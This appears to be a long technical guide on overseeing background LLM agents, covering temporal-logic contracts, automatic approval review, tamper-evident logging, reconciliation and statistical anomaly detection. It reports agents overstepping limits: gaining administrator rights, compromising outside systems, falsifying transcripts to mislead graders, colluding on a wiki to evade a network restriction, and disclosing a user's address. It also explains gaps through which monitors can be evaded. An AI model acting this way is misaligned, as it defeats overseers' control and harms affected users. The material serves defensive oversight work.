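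Some rules depend on the order of events. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, express these in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. The company might want a rule that the update agent never submits untested changes. Let e mean that the agent edits a file, t that a test run finishes with every test passed, and p that the agent requests a pull request. The rule is

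G(e → ((¬p U t) ∨ G ¬p)).

G means "at every step from here on", → means "if … then", ¬ means "not", U means "until" and ∨ means "or". In words, after any edit the agent must either wait for the tests to pass before requesting a pull request or never request one. The second alternative is necessary because "until" requires the tests to pass eventually. Without it, an agent that could not get the tests to pass and honestly gave up would break the rule.

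Software can turn the formula into a state machine with two working states, "clear" and "untested". An edit moves the machine to "untested", and a passing test run moves it back to "clear". If the agent tries to open a pull request in the "untested" state, the software blocks it. For example, if an agent edits, tests, edits again and then tries to open a pull request, the software blocks the fourth step. A counter can enforce the limit of one pull request per run.

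The software can check other rules only when the run ends. Let d mean that a system refuses the agent access and r that the agent mentions the refusal in its output. The rule G(d → F r), where F means "now or at some later step", requires the agent to mention every refusal. The software can't block anything while the run continues, because the agent may still comply. Xiao and colleagues treat such a requirement as pending and count it as broken if the run ends without the required step. Their contracts also separate what the agent must do from what its environment must provide, so engineers can tell a broken test service from an agent that broke a rule.

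On four benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues found their system competitive with monitors based on language models and other classifiers. It also gave the same verdict every time and took far less time per action. These results come from the system's own developers, and rules of this kind have clear gaps. A program can confirm that a report mentions a refusal, but not that the account is honest. An agent with a general tool for running commands may be able to submit changes without the pull-request tool, in which case the rule would never apply. The rules are much more reliable when the agent's tools are narrow. They are also hard to write. Ferrando calls translating ordinary requirements into temporal logic laborious and error-prone. Language models can draft the formulas, but he warns against accepting the drafts without formal validation.

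### Instructions and a permitted way to stop

Operators can also tell an agent to stay within its limits, and this appears to help a great deal. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models try to compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. It compared the generic instructions it uses for research models with the system prompt (standing instructions) and harness (the software that runs the agent's loop and supplies its tools) of its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, using the Codex prompt and harness could reduce the rate of these attempts to less than 1% of the rate under the generic instructions. OpenAI reports a similar reduction for the ChatGPT versions.

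OpenAI's report gives no absolute rates for this test, and "can drop" may describe the best case. The prompt and the harness also changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. If agents had originally made such an attempt in one run in five, a reduction to 1% of that rate would leave one run in 500, or four a day among 2,000 daily runs. The result is a good reason to write clear limits into the instructions, but the technical limits are still necessary because an agent can disregard instructions. Operators should also remove any wording that encourages agents to get around limits, such as Irregular's instruction to its agents to find a way past errors.

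An agent also needs an acceptable way to report that it cannot do a task. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent obtained administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward. The company running the agents should accept "cannot complete within limits", with a reason, as a valid result. Some agents will then give up on tasks that are merely difficult, so engineers need to check a sample of these results. A model trained to be persistent may rarely give this result, but if several runs of the same task end this way, the task probably needs fixing.

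### How broad consent defeats approval

The usual safeguard for irreversible actions is to ask a person first. According to OpenAI, Codex always requires approval when an outside tool's action is labelled destructive, but this works only if the tool's developer has applied the label. The safeguard also depends on whether the person understands what they are approving.

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted a stranger's offer for a keyboard and sent him Robb's address without Robb's knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reports that the keyboard was listed at 15 Canadian dollars. The buyer came to Robb's home to collect it at about 9:15 pm, and twelve minutes later Robb's account automatically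 replied that Robb was there. The buyer left at 9:38.

Robb had given permission, at least formally. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that Muse had let him allow messages to buyers once or always, and he chose "Allow Always". The standing reply included a pickup address he had entered himself. He expected Muse to ask again before accepting any particular offer. Meta said its review found no breach of his privacy settings, and according to Robb it promised to explain the permission more clearly.

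Robb's permission to message buyers covered acts with very different consequences. Answering a question about a keyboard is harmless, but disclosing a home address or agreeing to a sale is not. Once he had given that permission, no later approval step gave him a chance to object. Muse told him what had happened only after apologising to the buyer in his name. According to Techlicious, a Meta system called Sentinel approves every internet request Muse makes, but it would probably not have helped, because Robb had authorised messages to buyers. A better permission would have let Muse answer questions freely but required Robb's consent for each sale and each disclosure of the address.

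On another item, Muse seemingly suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the error. A formal rule could enforce a minimum price only if the agent had to make offers through a form with a price field, because a simple rule applied to free text would miss many ways of agreeing to a lower figure.

Professional users make similar choices. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had permanently approved every command that begins with "python". Python is a general-purpose programming language, so this lets an agent do almost anything the user's account can do. Other users approved commands they did not fully understand, out of fatigue or lack of expertise.

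### Automatic review of risky actions

OpenAI's alternative is auto-review, in which an automatic reviewer replaces the person who approves actions. OpenAI later tested this reviewer on runs from the Hugging Face incident. Codex works inside a sandbox, where most actions need no approval. To act outside it, such as by connecting to a blocked address or editing a file elsewhere, Codex submits a request. The reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect, then approves or denies the request with a reason. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Repeated denials end the run. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's boundaries don't change.

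Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer way in four cases and stopped for the user in three. If the same proportions held for the company's 118,000 actions a day, the reviewer would examine about 8,500 and deny about 83, and about 35 would have to wait for a person. If a run stops overnight, when no user is there to answer, it should end with the refusal in its report so that an engineer can decide in the morning.

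A new attempt after a refusal is a red flag if it goes outside the agent's limits. This distinction resolves the apparent conflict between Arora's view that such attempts are a red flag and the four cases in which Codex found another way. Operators can record each refusal and what followed it, and examine the runs in which the task specification did not allow the second route.

In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible operations, and 99.3% of attempts to use outside text to make the agent run hostile code or send out data. It denied 0.9% of real requests that users had approved, though approvals from tired users are an imperfect standard. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that it should not be treated as protection against a model that hides its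 intent. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do its work inside the sandbox, which auto-review does not check.

### Matching limits to consequences

A common objection to all these limits is that they remove the reason for having agents. Trębacz and colleagues make a version of it themselves, noting that frequent approval requests often make long background sessions impossible, and that frustrated users then switch to a mode with no enforced limits. Overly strict rules can therefore give an operator less control than moderate rules.

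The company can respond by setting limits according to how easily someone can reverse an act and how far its effects reach.

| | The run's own workspace | Shared company systems | Outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Proceed. Example: edit a copy of the code | Proceed if the specification lists the effect. Example: open a pull request | Automatic review. Example: request a quotation from a supplier |
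| Hard to reverse | Proceed within budget. Example: delete temporary files | An engineer approves. Example: delete an old sales table | An engineer approves each act, with no standing permission. Example: pay an invoice or send customer data |

Under this scheme, the nightly update needs no approval before its pull request. Most of the company's other work would probably need little, since about 93% of actions in OpenAI's snapshot never left the sandbox. The engineers focus on the few actions that could do lasting harm.

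Engineers should assign the tiers in advance, because an agent under pressure to finish has a reason to judge its own actions reversible. Some actions are harder to classify than they look. A message is trivial to send but can't always be undone, as Robb could not make the buyer forget his address. Small actions also add up. If each of 500 runs deletes one recoverable file, restoring them all may take days. Limits on reach should therefore apply to the daily total across runs as well as to each run.

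### Preferences among permitted options

None of these limits can stop a hidden preference among permitted options. Suppose a library that the sales-loading program uses will soon lose support, and the company broadens the agent's update task to include choosing a replacement. Three libraries would do equally well. If the agent always picks the one from a particular publisher, it still uses only permitted tools, stays within budget and leaves only the expected side effects. Its report can give a sensible reason each time. An engineer who approves the pull request sees one reasonable choice, and no rule about individual actions would flag it. An operator could detect the preference only by comparing choices across many runs or by varying the options.

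## Recording activity so that an agent's report can be checked

To compare agents' choices across many runs, an operator needs a record of each choice, preferably one that the agent did not write. Checking a single report also requires such a record. Reconciliation, which means comparing an agent's report with records the agent did not produce, works only if the agent could not have changed those records. Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that a monitor has "a real weak point" if it reads records that the agent it watches can edit.

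### Six layers of records

In the earlier example from the imaginary company, an agent was refused access to a database, used another job's account to load sales records from it, and reported only that the load had succeeded. Several systems could hold traces of what happened.

| Layer | What to record | What produces the record | Can the agent write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Every message, tool call and result, with reasoning where available | The harness | It supplies much of the content, and may be able to edit stored entries if they sit on a machine it controls |
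| Tool gateway | Each tool request, its details, whether the gateway allowed it, the result and the time | A separate service between the agent and its tools | No, but calls that bypass the gateway leave no entry |
| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, privileges gained | A sensor on the host machine, outside the agent's sandbox | No, unless it gains administrator rights on the host |
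| Network | The destination, time and volume of each connection | Firewalls and relay servers | No, though encryption usually hides the content |
| Identity services | Credentials that a run received, used or had refused | The service that issues and checks credentials | No, unless it gains administrator rights there |
| Billing and metering | Tokens, processor time, storage and money for each run | The AI supplier and the cloud provider | No, but the figures are coarse and may arrive late |

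In the sales example, the identity record would be the most useful, because it would show that a run of one job used another job's account. The network record would show only an ordinary connection to a database the company uses every night. The transcript should contain the refusal and the agent's reason for trying another account, which no other layer can supply.

On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights on a cluster running the software that held the agents' main message board. OpenAI copied the board the next day. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially altered it by then, but they could not rule it out. The company should therefore send each log entry within seconds to storage that no agent can reach. Since the incident, OpenAI has been setting up a common baseline of monitoring for identity, networks and the control plane (the systems that create and configure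 servers), and adding sensors on host machines.

Records can also lose information without any agent causing it. In an undated notice on its status page, OpenAI said that some audit events, including changes to users and projects, had lost the field identifying who acted. That field held the access key or the user's session and network address. OpenAI had not recorded this information anywhere else, so it could not restore it. If the company running the agents lost the same field, its engineers could see that a table had been deleted but not which of 2,000 runs deleted it.

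### Tracing every subtask to a request

To connect the layers, every entry needs an identifier for the run and another for whatever started it. In the nightly dependency update, this could work as follows:

1. At 02:00 the scheduler creates request Q17 and starts run A. It records Q17 as the parent of A.
2. The agent asks for two subagents to read release notes. The harness names them B and C and records A as the parent of both.
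3. Each of the three receives its own credentials. When B fetches a page, the gateway files the call under B because the credentials belong to B.
4. An engineer who finds the connection in the network record can follow B to A and A to Q17, and then look up the task specification.

The engineer can also work downwards, adding up the tokens used by A, B and C to check the total against the budget for the whole task.

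The software has to assign the identifiers, because an agent could give the wrong one by mistake or on purpose. In the July incident, the agents chose their own names on the message board, and one reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action. Some then began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent appears to have acted on a signature without checking it.

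An action that can't be traced to a request is worth investigating even if it looks harmless, though the cause will often be ordinary, such as an unregistered maintenance job. The trace also breaks when one run reads a file that an earlier run left, because no software passes an identifier between them. The company can partly fix this by recording which run last wrote each shared file and which runs read it.

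Entries also need exact times. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct those times and test their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times.

### A common format

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines shared formats for monitoring data. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation. Each span includes its own identifier and the identifier of the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* applies this format to agents. It defines separate operations for invoking an agent, executing a tool and querying a model, and standard names for the details of each operation.

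| What an engineer wants to know | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and which version of it | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` |
| Which session the operation belongs to | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Which model the software requested, and which one responded | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
| How many tokens the model read and wrote | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
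| What kind of error ended the operation | `error.type` |
| What instructions and messages the model received | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` |

The fields in the last row are opt-in. If the company never turned them on, it would know that a run used 400,000 tokens but not what the agent used them for.

Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, gives two rules for tasks that involve several agents. Every subagent should have its own name instead of inheriting its parent's, and the agent that delegates the work should record the handoff. An engineer can then see each delegation as a separate event.

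The format is still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's supplier and the addition of a reasoning token count. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now contains only a notice that the material has moved to its own repository. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the move took place in June 2026 and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Operators can use the conventions now, but they should record the version with every entry. If a field is renamed, a check that searches for the old name will find nothing, which operators could easily mistake for a lack of activity.

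A standard format does not make the entries reliable. Some agent software writes spans from the same process that runs the agent, and an agent with enough control over that machine could interfere with them. A span from the tool gateway is better evidence of a tool call than one from the agent's own process.

### Storage that reveals changes

Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not let the systems that write to it change or delete old ones. Someone with administrator rights might still get round this restriction, so operators can add a hash chain, which makes changes detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, any change to the text gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same code. The chain works like this:

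1. The log service combines the first entry r₁ with a fixed starting value h₀ and computes h₁ = H(h₀, r₁).
2. It computes a code for every later entry from that entry and the code before it: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).
3. Every five minutes it sends the latest code and the number of entries to a separate system, which different staff control.
4. To check the log, an auditor recomputes all the codes and compares the results with the saved ones.

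Suppose a log has five entries and an intruder changes the third from "refused" to "allowed". That changes h₃, and therefore h₄ and h₅. The intruder can recompute all three so that the log looks consistent, but the new h₅ will not match the copy on the separate system. If the intruder deletes the last two entries instead, the remaining chain is still valid, but the saved count of five shows that entries are missing.

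Entries written since the last saved code have no such protection. The company's agents take about 82 actions a minute, so an intruder could rewrite about 410 entries without detection just before each save. The chain also cannot restore the original text, so operators need a backup for that. Most importantly, the chain protects an entry only from the moment the log service receives it, so it will preserve an entry that was already false.

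A supplier's records can provide a second copy of the agent's activity log. A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes a platform from which business customers can export "immutable, time-windowed" log files within minutes. Customers have to trust the supplier that the files are immutable, but an agent working inside a customer's systems would find it hard to alter both copies in the same way.

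### Reconciling a run

Suppose the company asks an agent to retrain the program that forecasts sales. The report lists three training jobs that used 82 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU), but the cloud provider's meter shows 100. From earlier runs, the engineers know that starting the machine and loading the data takes about 6 minutes. The unexplained remainder is

100 − 82 − 6 = 12 GPU-minutes.

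The figure alone does not reveal the cause. The engineers need other records to separate the innocent explanations from the worrying ones.

| Possible explanation | Reading | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A training job crashed, and the agent repeated it without mentioning the first attempt | Innocent | The job log shows the same program start twice with the same data |
| The GPU sat idle while the agent waited for data | Innocent | Utilisation readings stay close to zero |
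| The provider bills in fixed blocks of time | Innocent | The billing rules and the length of each job account for the gap |
| The agent trained extra versions and kept the one that happened to score best on the test data | Worrying: pursuit of a proxy | The job log shows extra jobs, and the file log shows that each one read the test data |
| The agent ran a program that has nothing to do with forecasting | Worrying: a side task | The operating system's record names the program, and the network record shows any outside connections |
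| Another run used this run's credentials | Worrying, although the fault lies elsewhere | The identity record shows the credentials in use from a second machine |

The most useful record here is the operating system's log of which programs used the GPU and when. It might show 7 minutes for a crashed copy of the second job, 3 idle minutes, and 2 minutes for a program outside the task specification. The engineers could then set aside 10 of the 12 minutes and investigate the other 2.

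The engineers might never have looked at those 2 minutes if they had only the totals, because the overhead is an estimate. If starting up takes anywhere from 4 to 9 minutes, the unexplained remainder is between 9 and 14. The agent also reported the 82 minutes itself, and if it had claimed 94 minutes for the three jobs, there would be no gap. The engineers should therefore match each job in the report to a job in the log before they subtract anything.

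For files, database tables and messages, software can compare the recorded effects directly with the report and the task specification. Effects that appear in neither deserve attention first. If the agent reported an effect that the specification does not list, the specification may need an update. If the report lists something that the records don't show, such as tests that never ran, the claim may be false. At 2,000 runs a day, the company also has to decide how large a gap justifies an alert, which requires statistical comparison with other runs of the same task.

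Reconciliation does little to detect optimisation that uses only authorised resources. If the update agent always chose one publisher's libraries, every record would match its report, because the agent would have omitted only its reason for the choice, which no meter measures. Arora lists using an authorised tool for an unintended purpose among the behaviours that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss.

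Reconciliation can also miss activity that leaves its clearest traces on someone else's systems. Arora says that when agents from different companies negotiate or exchange data, no single company can see the whole interaction, because half of it happens on another company's systems.

### Two statements about altered transcripts

After the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI published statements about the reliability of agents' records that seem hard to reconcile.

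| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Records concerned | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, nearly all from 7 July onwards | "The logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see" |
| Finding | Clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, that agents had altered the record of some tool calls | No attempt that OpenAI observed had affected these logs |
| Extent | Small tests that were easy to spot | Agents "sometimes" made such attempts, with no count |
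| Main limit | The automated search missed some cases, so the true share is probably higher | The statement covers only attempts that OpenAI noticed |

The two documents do not establish whether OpenAI's monitors read the same transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues. Wijk and colleagues say the alterations appear in those transcripts. They also guess that any automated check would have used records like these, not the copies that agents could reach from inside their environments. If the monitors read the same transcripts, OpenAI's statement is wrong on a plain reading. Both statements can be true if the monitors use some other record, but OpenAI's report does not describe one.

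The statements are also compatible if OpenAI meant only that agents had not changed entries after its systems stored them. The investigators found no successful case of that either. The alterations they did find were made before the entries reached the transcript, so the log could be intact and still give a false account of what happened. This reading of OpenAI's statement seems the most likely, though it is an inference. Neither document discusses the other's claims, because the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published and confirming it was outside their scope.

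Arora gave a higher figure, saying roughly one in five of the agents had tried to tamper with their records. In the investigation, one in five is the minimum share that expressed clear interest in tampering, and far fewer are known to have succeeded. Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI agree that the agents mainly wanted to mislead automated graders and rarely tried to deceive people, and that they discussed this openly in their reasoning. The transcripts therefore still contained good evidence of the attempts to falsify them.

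Missing entries were more common than altered ones. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because its environment had reset during the run, and some appeared to end early. An operator can check for missing and altered entries by matching every tool call in a transcript with the gateway's entry and the operating system's record of what ran. Software can do this for all 118,000 of the company's daily actions. Most mismatches will probably come from crashes and delays, but if the records describe different actions, an engineer should review the run the same day.

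### Retention, privacy and cost

OpenAI's recent discoveries suggest that keeping records for 30 days is not long enough. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach of 19 June by 12 August, 54 days later. On 29 September it found that agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires in June, at least 91 days earlier, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). An operator that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had the June logs on either date.

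Longer retention creates a privacy problem because the company's transcripts contain customer data from the tables its agents read. AI suppliers disagree about how much they need to keep. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI accepts that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions, but says supplier retention conflicts with many customers' security obligations.

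OpenAI is testing an alternative called Private Safety Processing with early customers. An automated system reviews content in encrypted storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert. Customers receive the full alert and can investigate it using information in their own systems. This protects privacy better but leaves most of the investigation to the customer, and a customer with poor records would have little to investigate with.

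The company could keep times, identifiers, destinations and token counts in its own records for a year, but delete the text of messages after 90 days unless an alert is open. If the records are in a hash chain, it can put only a hash of each message in the chain and keep the message elsewhere. It should compute each hash from the message and a random value, and delete that value along with the message. Otherwise someone could recover a short item, such as a telephone number, by hashing every possible number and looking for a match.

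Storing transcripts is cheap. If they averaged one megabyte each, the company would produce 2 gigabytes a day and 730 gigabytes a year, which would fit on one ordinary disk. Reading them closely costs far more. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of model time in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript, although that figure includes their analysis of the message board. At the same rate, the company would pay about $600,000 a day to read its 2,000 runs. Routine checks should cost much less, because the transcripts from the incident often ran to millions of tokens and the investigators studied them in unusual depth.

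OpenAI is searching its own old records at a much larger scale, reportedly at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The review covers 50 petabytes of logs, which OpenAI compares to English text that would take one person 66 million years to read without a break. El Balad's *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها* reports that OpenAI is using AI tools to work through the logs month by month, looking for cases in which models reached or changed websites, or handled passwords and other credentials.

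OpenAI has said the review could take several months. Ninety days at the reported rate would cost $45 million, and the company plans to add computing power. Better indexes might have made the search cheaper. For example, if each network connection is labelled with the identifier of its run, an engineer can list every run that contacted a government website and read only their transcripts.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

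The EU AI Act will set minimum logging requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires that these systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes into use. Article 19 requires providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

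Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. They must keep the logs under their control for the same minimum period, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and assign competent people to oversee it. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act also applies to some providers and deployers outside the EU, for example when people use the system's output in the EU.

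High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or act as safety components in critical infrastructure, as well as AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. The company's dependency updates and sales loads would almost certainly fall outside these categories. If the company used a background agent to rank job applicants, the duties would normally apply.

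The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and in August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 12 does not require that a system be unable to alter its own logs, so an operator could have the required records and still be unable to rely on them. It is also unclear whether a full transcript counts as an automatically generated log. If it does, the company's 90-day limit would be too short, because the company would have to keep an applicant-ranking agent's messages for at least six months unless data protection law required earlier deletion.

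## Detecting anomalies across many tasks

When reconciliation leaves 12 GPU-minutes unexplained, an engineer needs to compare the run with others of the same task to tell whether the gap is unusual. Pooling many runs also lets operators find effects too small to notice in any one of them, such as thirty extra seconds of computing time or a consistent preference for one publisher's libraries.

### Building a baseline for each kind of task

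Security teams have long used software that learns how each employee normally behaves. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, written by an executive at the security company Exabeam, explains why those patterns don't transfer to agents. Most employees work predictable hours from familiar places with the same applications, but an agent may legitimately work around the clock and contact dozens of services within seconds. At the imaginary company, an office-hours rule would flag the 02:00 dependency update every night and miss a side task that ran at noon.

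The article recommends a separate baseline for each agent. For the company, a baseline for each task type is more useful, because the same agent may load sales records in one run and delete old tables in the next. Engineers could build it in four steps:

1. Group the runs that share a task specification, model version, instructions and set of tools.
2. Repeat the task often enough to see how much it varies. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends repeated runs for this purpose, because results vary substantially even on identical tasks.
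3. Examine a sample of those runs in detail and leave out any with known faults.
4. For each measurement, record the typical value and the range that contains 99% of runs, then check that range against later runs.

| Measurement | What to compare with the baseline | A common innocent cause of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Compute beyond the declared work | Metered use, minus what the jobs in the report account for | A crashed job that the agent repeated |
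| Duration | Total time, and time spent waiting | A slow database |
| Destinations contacted | Addresses new to this task type, and the amount of data sent to each | A supplier's new address |
| Subtasks started | The number of subagents, and how many generations deep they go | An unusually large input |
| Privileges gained | Any access right the run did not start with | An outdated task specification |
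| Writes to shared services | Writes outside the expected side effects | A test log that nobody listed |
| Retries after a refusal | Attempts to reach the same thing by a different route | A temporary outage |

In most types of task, agents normally gain no privileges, so a single case deserves attention without any statistics. Compute and duration are much noisier. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran a coding agent 2,700 times on five tasks, with 15 repeats of each combination of task description and reasoning effort. Under identical settings, costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 in either direction, so most runs of a task that typically costs 100 would cost between about 75 and 134. The spread grew almost in proportion to the average cost. Engineers should therefore compare costs as ratios, or on a logarithmic scale, instead of using one fixed margin for both cheap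 and expensive tasks.

Other studies found similar noise. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the most expensive run on a coding problem generally used twice as many tokens as the cheapest. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) warns that a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise.

### A small effect in one run and in 2,000

Suppose, for simplicity, that the company's runs use an average of 100 compute units with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 20. Smékal's results correspond to a standard deviation nearer 30, so 20 is somewhat optimistic. Now suppose that every run spends an extra 3 units on something nobody assigned. In one run, this is

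3 / 20 = 0.15 standard deviations,

which is far too small to notice. The average of many runs varies much less than a single run does. If the 2,000 runs vary independently, the standard error, which is the standard deviation of their average, is

20 / √2,000 ≈ 0.45 units.

The extra 3 units are then about 6.7 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. Even with a standard deviation of 30, they would be about 4.5 standard errors.

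Real runs are not independent. They share databases and networks, and on a day when a database is slow, many of them use more compute. Suppose these shared conditions move every run up or down together, with a standard deviation of 4 units from day to day. The standard deviation of the daily average becomes

√(4² + 0.45²) ≈ 4.02 units,

and the signal falls to 3 / 4.02 ≈ 0.75. More runs would not help, because they would all have the same good or bad day. The company could average over more days instead, but it would need about 16 independent days for the signal to reach three standard errors, even if the engineers knew the true baseline exactly.

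Comparing two groups of runs on the same day detects extra work much faster because the variation they share cancels out. If 1,000 runs use a new model version and 1,000 use the old one, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.89 units. An extra 3 units in the new version alone would be about 3.4 standard errors after one day. This comparison fails if both groups do the extra work. To cover that case, engineers can run a fixed program every hour, with no agent involved, and measure its compute use to estimate the day's conditions. The correction depends on how closely the program resembles the agents' work, since a slow database won't affect a program that never uses it.

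Pooling also works for choices. In the earlier example, an agent chooses among three equally good libraries. If it had no preference, it would choose a given publisher's library in about 13 of 40 runs. A count of 30 would be more than five standard deviations above that. This would establish a preference but not a motive, because the agent may have seen that publisher's code more often in training. Engineers can then swap the publishers' names on the libraries and check whether the agent's choice follows the name.

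### The arithmetic of many alarms

A common rule raises an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its average in either direction. If the measurement follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), this happens by chance 0.27% of the time. With 20 measurements on each of 2,000 runs, the company would expect

20 × 2,000 × 0.0027 = 108

false alarms a day, even if every agent did exactly what it should. A skewed distribution makes this worse. If all 20 measurements varied as Smékal's costs did and the engineers applied the rule to the raw values, they could expect about 390. Using logarithms would bring the number back to about 108.

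The company could raise the threshold to about 4.2 standard deviations, which would leave one false alarm a day under the normal distribution. A run would then have to use about 84 extra compute units to be likely to trigger the alarm. The company could instead keep the three-sigma threshold but require two measurements in the same run to exceed it. That would produce fewer than three false alarms a day if the measurements were independent. But compute and duration rise together, so the engineers should count closely related measurements as one. They should also exempt privileges and unlisted destinations from the two-measurement requirement, because a single serious violation may affect only one measurement.

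### A test for slow drift

The cumulative-sum test adds up small excesses over time. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) traces it to a 1954 paper by Page. The formula is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − allowance),

where x(t) is the new measurement and S starts at zero. The allowance is a margin that keeps ordinary variation from building up. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), which applies the test to electricity demand, sets the allowance at half the smallest rise worth detecting. If S would become negative, it returns to zero, so a long quiet period does not offset a later increase.

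For the company, the baseline is 100 units and the smallest rise worth detecting is 3, so the allowance is 1.5. In the table below, x(t) is the average compute per run on day t. The extra work begins on day 3, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 10.

| Day | x(t) | x(t) − 101.5 | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 102.5 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 104.0 | +2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 101.0 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
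| 5 | 106.5 | +5.0 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 99.5 | −2.0 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 104.5 | +3.0 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 105.0 | +3.5 | 12.5 (alarm) |

A three-sigma rule would miss the extra work, because the highest daily average is 106.5 and the rule would require 112 with a daily standard deviation of about 4. The cumulative-sum test raises the alarm on the sixth day of extra work. By a standard approximation, a threshold of 10 would detect a rise of 3 units in about six days on average and produce a false alarm about every six weeks. A threshold of 16 would produce a false alarm about every five months but take about ten days to detect the same rise.

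Operators can also apply the test within a single run, with one measurement per step. The test counts observations, so it doesn't matter whether an agent takes fifty steps in a minute or waits ten minutes for one to finish. *Bistable by Construction* warns that many production monitors use running averages that fade at a fixed rate in clock time. These can fail when an agent works faster or slower than the engineers expected.

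### Runs and shared resources as a graph

When runs coordinate, each run's measurements may stay within its baseline. To look for coordination, operators can draw a graph in which each run, file, table, credential and network address is a point, and lines join each run to everything it touched. *SentinelAgent* (2025) uses a graph of agents' interactions to look for anomalies in single points, single lines and whole paths. At the company, a suspicious point might be a folder that suddenly attracts many runs, and a suspicious line might join a dependency update to a customer table. In a suspicious path, one run might write a file, and a second run might read it and then contact an outside address.

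The engineers should first remove the links that task specifications explain, such as every update run's use of the package store. They can then trace the remaining runs back to their original requests and look for objects that unrelated runs share. Suppose one run in 1,000, or two a day, accidentally leaves an unlisted file in a certain shared folder. If 12 runs from different tasks do so on the same day, chance is a very poor explanation, because independent runs would reach 12 less than once in 500,000 days. The runs may still have an innocent common cause, such as a faulty library that all 12 installed, so an engineer has to open the files.

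Objects that nearly every run uses make this analysis much harder. A service used by all 2,000 runs links almost two million pairs of runs, while a file used by five runs links only ten. Murtuza (2026) encountered this problem in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* when analysing edits to a small German-language wiki. For about six weeks in mid-2026, thousands of agents that described themselves as OpenAI models used the wiki to pass on answers to their tasks and share a way round a network restriction. Murtuza examined pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours of each other. Adding eight busy pages raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513.

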